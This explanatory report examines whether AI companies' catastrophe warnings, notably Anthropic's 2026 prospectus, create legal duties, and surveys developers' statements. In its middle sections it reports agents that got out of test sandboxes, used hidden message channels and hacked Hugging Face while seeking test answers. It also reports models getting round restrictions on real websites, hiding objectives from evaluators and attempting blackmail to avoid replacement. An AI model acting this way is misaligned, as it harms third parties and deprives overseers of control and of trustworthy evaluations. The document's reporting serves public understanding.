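# Should AI companies' own warnings of catastrophe shape their governance and disclosure duties?

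## How can a company's own warning create a legal duty?

Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have said publicly that their own systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. In 2026 such statements began to appear in securities filings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included them in its prospectus, the document (Form S-1) that a company files with the SEC, the US securities regulator, before selling shares to the public. Some people think a company that calls its product a danger to humanity has taken on a duty to address that danger. Others reply that such a rule would penalize only the companies that give warnings.

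Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that, given the harm a catastrophic AI incident could do, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover it (quoted in full in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In the next sentence, quoted by the National Law Review, it added that it might be left with "potentially significant uninsured losses". A statement like this can matter in law even if, on its face, it only describes the insurance market and commits the company to nothing. It can do so in four ways: as evidence of what the company knew, as a representation on which others rely, as a promise, or as the trigger of a statutory duty.

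### Evidence, representation, promise, trigger

A company's warning matters most as evidence in tort cases, which are civil suits in which an injured person seeks a remedy, usually money, from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In negligence, the most common kind, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm, and much depends on what the defendant could foresee. The duty comes from the danger and from the relationship between the parties. The warning only helps to prove that the defendant was aware of the danger, and courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own words for that purpose. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, go further and claim that product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew", and punitive damages on whether the seller knew the danger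 and sold anyway. This slightly oversimplifies the law, because some product claims require no proof of knowledge, and proving knowledge is never enough to win one. As Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out, a defendant can still contest duty, injury and causation.

Plaintiffs have already used the insurance sentence as evidence. On November 12, 2026, two days after Anthropic filed an amended prospectus containing it, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California court. They want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs restate the sentence to mean that the possible harm is so great that all insurers together may be unable to underwrite it.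 The paraphrase is close, but it leaves out "expertise". Anthropic wrote of "capacity or expertise", and insurers can lack expertise simply because a product is new, even if it is harmless. Anthropic also didn't say in that sentence how likely such an incident is.

The sentence is good evidence that Anthropic took seriously the possibility of a loss too large to insure, but it is little evidence that the company knew of any particular defect. Someone whose network a Claude agent had broken into would find stronger evidence of what the company knew in another passage of the prospectus. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic disclosed there that models had bypassed "network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a closed-off environment for testing software) and had granted themselves permissions.

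A company's knowledge can also concern a single user. Victims of the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's leaders knew their product was dangerous. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over talk of gun violence, and chose not to alert the authorities although some of its safety staff urged it to. OpenAI's knowledge of this user bears on that one decision, whereas a general warning about AI is not tied in this way to a particular injury.

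A representation can itself be a legal wrong if it was false or misleading and someone relied on it in making a decision. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) applied this idea to risk factors, the passages in a prospectus on what could make the investment lose value. The article appeared on a vendor-run site before the public filing. According to the article, a company that lists its risks assures prospective shareholders that the list reflects its managers' real view of the dangers, and it can be held liable for what it tells them.

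The insurance sentence affects an investor's claim differently. An investor who loses money after an uninsured accident has a weak complaint, because Anthropic told her it might happen. Her complaint would be stronger if Anthropic had known more than it wrote. If, hypothetically, every insurer it approached had already refused, "may be unable" would have presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. A fuller warning therefore tends to protect the company against investors, although the same words may help an injured plaintiff in another case.

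Customers also rely on companies' statements. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards and, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, some of the companies' marketing materials. With those materials, the commission could compare a cheerful advertisement with the grave warnings in a prospectus and ask whether the advertisement misled people. It has not said that it is pursuing that theory.

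A promise commits the speaker to future conduct, and Anthropic's sentence about insurance does not commit the company to hold reserves, compensate victims, or keep a model back until someone would insure it. Anthropic came closer to a promise in September 2023, when it published the first version of its safety framework, a developer's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company committed in that framework to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

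It is unclear whether anyone could have held Anthropic to the earlier text. A contract needs an exchange between parties, and a policy addressed to the whole world has no obvious counterparty. US courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange, under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, but only for someone who reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. It is hard to identify anyone who meets that test.

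Finally, a statute can attach a duty to what a company concludes. Under US federal vehicle safety law, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it bears on safety must notify the government and the owners. Securities law has a similar effect on the insurance sentence, but the duty arises before the company writes it. A company selling shares must disclose material risks, meaning those important enough that a reasonable investor would take them into account. If an uninsurable loss was a material risk to Anthropic's business, Anthropic had to disclose it. Once it has done so, the disclosure rules do not require it to add a safeguard.

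A better candidate for a trigger is a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. In an amended filing, the company said it may soon reach the point its safety policy calls "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch. The assessment concerned future models, not current ones. Because it measures the company against its own policy, it has legal force only where a statute requires developers to follow the policies they publish.

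### To disclose, to take care, to govern

If a warning does create or prove a duty, the type of duty determines what the company or its directors must do. A company meets a duty to disclose by speaking to investors, a regulator or the public. It can meet a duty to take care only through its actions, such as testing, building safeguards or perhaps not releasing a model at all. A duty to govern the company in a certain way falls on the directors and concerns who makes decisions and what they must consider.

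Anthropic met a duty to disclose when it published the sentence about insurance, but publishing it did not amount to taking care to prevent harm. A warning to investors does not help a hospital whose systems fail in an AI-driven attack.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Directors sign a prospectus, so they could not easily claim later that the possibility of an uninsurable loss had never come up. Knowing about that risk does not by itself determine what they must do about it. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the risks in the filing amount to "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences", but that is a business judgement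 and does not settle directors' legal obligations.

People who argue about AI warnings often slide from one of these duties to another. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs write that the defendants "have been frank", and they conclude that the defendants "must be stopped". That is a large step, from disclosure to about the most demanding form a duty of care could take. To justify it, they also plead that independent experts support the warnings and that AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, including a platform that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026.

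### Who speaks, and what is said

The common shorthand "Anthropic says AI could kill everyone" combines statements by different speakers. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, a Reuters article, reported on three of them: the company in its draft prospectus, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", and an employee giving his own estimate.

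The prospectus is the most carefully worded of the three, and readers can assume that each "may" and "could" in it is deliberate. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on June 1, 2026, and amended it five times before filing publicly on October 26. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that when SEC staff review a confidential draft, they may ask the company to substantiate its claims or say more about risks.

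A chief executive normally has authority to speak for the company, and a court will often treat his words as the company's own, but he writes more freely than its lawyers do. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within as little as six months to a year an AI system might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this warning with the company's S-1 filing, which said, without giving a date, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" for investors. That is a critic's interpretation, and a difference in tone between an essay and a prospectus does not make either one false, but a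 plaintiff who alleged that the filing was misleading would want to explore it.

The employee was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as writing on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and then that "I personally" put the chance above 10% within a decade. The change from "we" to "I" matters because only the first statement claims to report what anyone else thinks. Anthropic declined to comment on its employees' posts, according to *Anthropic-chefen*, an article in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS.

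A plaintiff in federal court could quite possibly use Hubinger's words against his employer, because the rule there admits an employee's statement against the company if it concerned the employee's work and the employee still worked there. California's rule is narrower and requires that the company had authorised the employee to speak for it. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced his resignation from Anthropic the day before. Coxon accused the company of "gambling with our lives" after he had resigned, so his statement would probably fall outside both rules, and a plaintiff would need him as a witness.

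The type of statement matters as much as the speaker. Anthropic's report that models got round network restrictions is a statement of fact, which was either true or false on the day the company made it. An opinion is harder to challenge, because a person can honestly hold a mistaken one. Challengers usually argue that the speaker did not believe it or left out something that undercut it. Amodei's remark about the internet is a forecast of what AI could soon do. Events will test it, but a failed forecast is not necessarily a lie. A probability is the hardest to test. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he meant anything from the destabilising of social systems to severe misuse to existential threats. No single outcome could refute the figure, and it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction,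 though people tend to quote it as one. As State of AI observed of Hubinger's number, a personal probability for an unprecedented event is a considered guess, not a measurement.

The insurance sentence is a hedged opinion about what other companies could afford or would know how to price. It rests on the claim that a catastrophic incident, if it happened, could cause very large harm. Someone could honestly hold that opinion while thinking such an incident very unlikely.

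### Knowing and saying

One intuition is that anyone who knows of a danger must act on it. A landlord who writes to his tenants that the stairs are rotten has helped them, but he still has to mend the stairs, and if he never does, the letter makes his conduct look worse. AI developers know their systems better than almost any outsider. If their warnings had no consequences, a company could call its product dangerous and carry on as before.

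The other intuition is that companies punished for candour will stop being candid. VandeHei and Allen argue that the companies that warn most honestly give their opponents the most evidence, and they expect company lawyers to press for milder language. They name no company that has gone quiet, so this remains a prediction, but the incentive is clear. Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models and only one of them says so. A rule that binds only the developer that gave the warning leaves the public exposed to the other's model and gives both a reason to stay quiet in future.

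The legal duty comes from knowing about a danger, whether or not one has warned of it. A landlord who knows his stairs are unsafe must repair them even if he has never written a letter about them. Silence also carries legal risk, since failure to warn is a standard ground for a product claim. But outsiders often learn what an AI company knows only from what it says, so in practice a duty based on knowledge tends to depend on what the company has said.

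A legislature could base duties on what a company builds rather than on what it says. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to make frontier developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose results and incidents as they go. These duties would apply whether or not a developer had warned of catastrophe. They would still depend a good deal on developers reporting their own test results honestly, so the worry about candour would remain.

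## What have AI companies said about catastrophic and infrastructure risk?

Executives at frontier developers warned of catastrophe years before Anthropic filed its prospectus. The early warnings were about what future systems might do, but by the autumn of 2026 executives were also citing things their own models had already done.

### Early warnings, 2023 to January 2026

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability of extinction and made no commitments on behalf of their companies. People often remember the statement as stronger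 than it was. Siasat's *The AI race is the danger, say the people who built it* says the signatories called AI an extinction risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, but they compared only the priority these dangers deserve.

Elon Musk had used starker words the month before, telling Fox News in April 2023 that AI had the potential for "civilization destruction" and that the chance, however small one might think it, was not trivial. Musk was then setting up xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. In March he had also signed an open letter, mentioned in Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, that called for a six-month pause in training AI, but no pause took place.

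Amodei was more specific in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, warning that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. His 25% estimate of September 2025 had no timeframe. A few months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both a belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about it. He also wrote in the essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Someone could accept that comparison and still think the danger remote.

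### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. In each problem, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes with no internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal service that was connected to the internet.

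OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training runs in May, agents discovered they could leave one another messages in Artifactory and make it send requests to the internet for them. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to post them. Two days later, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The agents used the credentials along with zero-days, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. According to Down To Earth, about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board and 700 of them coordinated the attack.

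The agents were looking for answers to the test. Most already had the flag, but they kept going because they had read that ExploitGym's grader also checks how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so much of this effort didn't help them cheat. Some agents that came across the messages concluded that the plan was unethical and declined to join.

OpenAI's account of what it had known changed over the following weeks. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16. In its August 26 post, OpenAI added that one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board as early as late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*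 (2026) concluded from the accompanying technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's own report to learn what its staff noticed in May and June.

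In the August post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The company meant that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The condition about safeguards matters because OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. Even so, OpenAI was now speaking as a company about events on its own computers, which none of the signatories had done in 2023. It also expected many other developers' models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

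OpenAI had already changed some of its plans by then. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited the incident as one of two reasons for strengthening safeguards during training. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing to release. On August 26, its largest planned run was still on hold.

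Other developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic published its account on July 30. According to Siasat, an agent under test put a booby-trapped file on a public site where programmers get software, and 15 real systems installed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the agent entered the company's database using passwords the file had leaked. Down To Earth reports that Claude breached three organisations in all during such tests, and that Meta disclosed a similar incident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in its *Incident Report* of August 4 that it had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and that in ten of those runs an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations.

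In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and found a way around it. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These actions did far less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they are harder to dismiss as a hazard of hacking tests because some happened while Anthropic was using Claude for its own work.

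### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei in September 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He announced his resignation on X on September 8. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He also claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press privately admit they are afraid.

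Coxon offered an explanation for why such people keep building it. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to build it first. He was hopeful about agreements between US developers to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

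Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the belief, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He added that the risk from present models is low, so his estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems are building their own successors, a process he said was moving faster than Anthropic had thought.

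Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who leads work on supervising advanced models, wrote that developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad within the next few years, and that the most senior employees tend to be the most worried. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes him and also covers Anthropic's August risk assessment. In that assessment, the company rated as low the risk that its models would become misaligned and exploit a powerful organisation's systems. It gave a similarly low rating to the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

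The company's assessment and Hubinger's estimate are compatible because the company was rating a nearer danger than the one he had in mind. Readers could easily confuse the two. The summary at the top of The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to Anthropic, while the article itself correctly attributes it to Hubinger.

Amodei had already joined more than 1,000 tech employees who asked Washington at the end of July to support a coordinated slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for improving models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him how a large group of agents could behave.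 He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he argued that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe.

The warning that agents could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months comes from that second argument. Amodei imagined the swarm using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was describing what agents might become able to do, assuming that capabilities kept growing quickly and alignment stayed about as poor as it had been in July. His period runs from March to September 2027. If no takeover happens by then, that won't show he was wrong, since developers may have improved their safeguards or the swarm may never have formed.

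Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also proposed that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits, followed if possible by an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not ask for a halt to training. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, which limits how far he thinks they can slow down. Siasat reports that Altman and Musk backed him on X within a day, though supporting a slower pace does not commit either of them to his timetable for the internet.

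### Power, water and other essential services

Warnings about extinction concern future systems. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon himself told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that the worst they can do is hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Developers' statements about critical infrastructure (systems such as power and water whose failure would endanger the public) are mostly about hacking.

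Anthropic gave one of the most concrete warnings in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2. Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. About 50 partners had joined in April and had since found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, including organisations in power, water, health care and communications. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

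That estimate describes how many people depend on the software. Anthropic gave no probability of an attack and did not claim that Claude would carry one out. But it predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and could release them without safeguards against misuse. It also admitted that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either.

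OpenAI rates models under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated earlier ones no higher than "High" for hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, a model in development. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

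OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), adding that Astra would need "the right tools and access". Two days later, it released the model to the public with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The rating measures what the model could do, and OpenAI's case for releasing it rests on the safeguards around it. "Critical" is a level on OpenAI's scale and doesn't mean that anyone has shown Astra can shut down a power grid.

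To test the rating, the outside security firm Irregular had Astra work on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39% of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network, no login credentials for the network, and the goal of taking control of its research section. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that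 AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still told organisations to reassess their risks.

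Zero Energy is a fictional commercial research company, not a power supplier. AISI's more relevant test for infrastructure is Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. AISI wrote that by May a newer version had completed both of the simulations AISI was then using. This result is more relevant to real waterworks and power stations, but it still comes from a simulation.

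### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google's warnings appear mostly in technical documents. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a safety framework that identifies levels of capability, in hacking and other areas, at which a model could cause severe harm without countermeasures. An April 2025 paper by its researchers on the safety of AI as capable as people gives events that permanently destroy humanity as clear examples of severe harm.

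Warnings from SpaceX's AI division have come mainly from Musk, who has said a great deal about catastrophe, usually in interviews or on X. In 2025, before it became part of SpaceX, xAI published a risk management framework that covered malicious use and loss of control, but the company said little else on the subject.

Of the three companies' leaders, Meta's were the least inclined to talk about extinction, at least until the end of 2025. They did not sign the 2023 statement, and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears in 2024 as "complete B.S." Meta was more forthcoming about hacking. Its February 2025 framework listed an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network among the catastrophic outcomes the company wanted to prevent. The Astra models did something close to this in AISI's simulation.

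## What did AI companies tell investors in their prospectuses?

An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss in its prospectus the material factors that make its shares risky and to explain how each one affects the company or the shares. A danger to the public therefore belongs among the risk factors only if it could also cost investors money. Anthropic had to present its warnings about dangers to humanity as risks to the company or its shares.

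### Versions of Anthropic's filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC but had not yet set a price or a number of shares. By late September a version was circulating among investors, and reporters had read it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The public filing of October 26 was the seventh version. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that submits drafts confidentially must publish its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the shares to investors. All seven versions are now on EDGAR, the SEC's public database.

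On November 2, Anthropic filed an amendment that mostly supplied missing figures. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion and leases and purchase commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic filed another amendment on November 10.

Journalists have published several page counts, which belong to different versions:

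| Document | Pages | Pages of risk factors | Share | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, leaked September draft | 261 (main body) | about 80 | 31% | Wang and Soni |
| Anthropic, public S-1 of October 26 | 335 | 93 | 28% | Boston 25 News |
| SpaceX, prospectus for its June listing | 277 (main body) | about 38 | 14% | Wang and Soni |

The 31% figure counts only the main body of the document, so the fall to 28% doesn't show that Anthropic trimmed its warnings. Not all of these pages concern dangerous AI. The Los Angeles Times describes the leaked draft's 80 pages as being about risks from the technology, but they also cover ordinary commercial hazards, such as Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers. In the public filing, Anthropic also discussed local opposition to data centres and its dispute with the Pentagon.

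### Dangers to the public and to the business

Anthropic's gravest warning is that advanced AI, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic singled out systems that people misuse, copy, turn into weapons or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy. The September draft, as quoted in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, already contained the phrase, which remained after the final edits.

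Anthropic told investors that a serious incident, even one caused by another developer's model, could lead to "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, any of which could hurt its business. These consequences would follow a disaster that most people survived. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

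Prospectuses normally discuss catastrophes in terms of reputation and regulation, though this may seem callous. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus dated June 1, 2026, SpaceX warned that a launch accident could kill people, and listed reputational harm and legal liability among the resulting losses. The SEC's rule calls for this kind of explanation, so we can infer little from the commercial language about how much a company cares.

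Anthropic also warned in the September draft that models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to resist shutdown, conceal information and do something resembling blackmail. In the public filing, CBS News found a warning that a model might use blackmail to persuade people to "preserve the model's continued operation or access". Anthropic had already reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail during testing, in an invented scenario in which an engineer planned to replace it.

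These models also pose a risk to Anthropic's business because the company relies on them to do its work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that the models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misbehaving model could spoil that work, add weaknesses to Anthropic's systems or pass them on to the next model. Investors could lose money this way long before any model threatened the public. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what misbehaving models mean for Anthropic's ability to grow.

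Safety tests may not catch such a model. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic wrote in the September draft that models' potential awareness of its evaluations was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test can behave well during it, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Anthropic added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, and that it might learn of them only after release, when they had already caused a serious incident. Nolan found that Anthropic also admitted in the public filing that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives. Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is also a commercial problem, because the company emphasises safety to attract business customers, and its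 evidence comes largely from tests.

In a passage on misuse that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warned that people could use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and said that bad actors had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the company also described its defences, including guardrails and programmes that reserve some access for trusted users. If those defences failed, Anthropic expected harm to its business, including lawsuits. The passage is much less specific than the company's June announcement about Project Glasswing, in which it estimated how many people an attack could affect.

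The last of these risks is that AI research outpaces safeguards. Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution to its own research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Flaws could also pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. Anthropic listed the business consequences as safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation.

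This risk is unusual because it comes from something Anthropic is trying to do. Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Shareholders are therefore exposed both to research going too slowly, which may let competitors overtake the company, and to research going too fast, which may lead Anthropic to release a model it hasn't properly checked. In the September draft, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni point out that it released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down.

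### Was Anthropic frank with investors?

The day after Hubinger posted his warning that AI could kill all humans, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The lawyers had by then been revising the prospectus for three months.

The companies described the danger as a concern that people have. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged the concern exists even "within our organization". Hubinger does have that concern, but Anthropic's wording commits the company to much less than his "we really do earnestly believe", because a company can report that its staff are worried without sharing the worry. Hubinger also gave a probability, whereas Anthropic's sentence about existential risk describes conditions that would make the danger worse without giving a probability.

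The two accounts are closer on alignment. Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence, and the company told investors that its tests have a serious limitation, that its measurements may get worse and that its safeguards may fall behind. An investor who read both would have good reason to doubt that the company has alignment under control.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was still holding back. He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering matter. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Wang and Soni report that in the September draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain,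 but did not disclose how much it spends. Outside the prospectus, the company has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

Most journalists had the opposite reaction. Nolan called the risk factors perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public, and Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. In September, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, praised the company's "unique set of disclosures" and said that people were "just reacting to a draft". Anthropic kept the most alarming phrase in the public version, which weakens his point about the draft.

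Both reactions can be right. Anthropic's warnings are extraordinary compared with those of other companies selling shares, which is the comparison the journalists were making. Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere, and its passage on existential risk is milder than Hubinger's post or Amodei's September essay. Whether this difference could mislead investors in the legal sense is a separate question.

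### Signs of the SEC's influence

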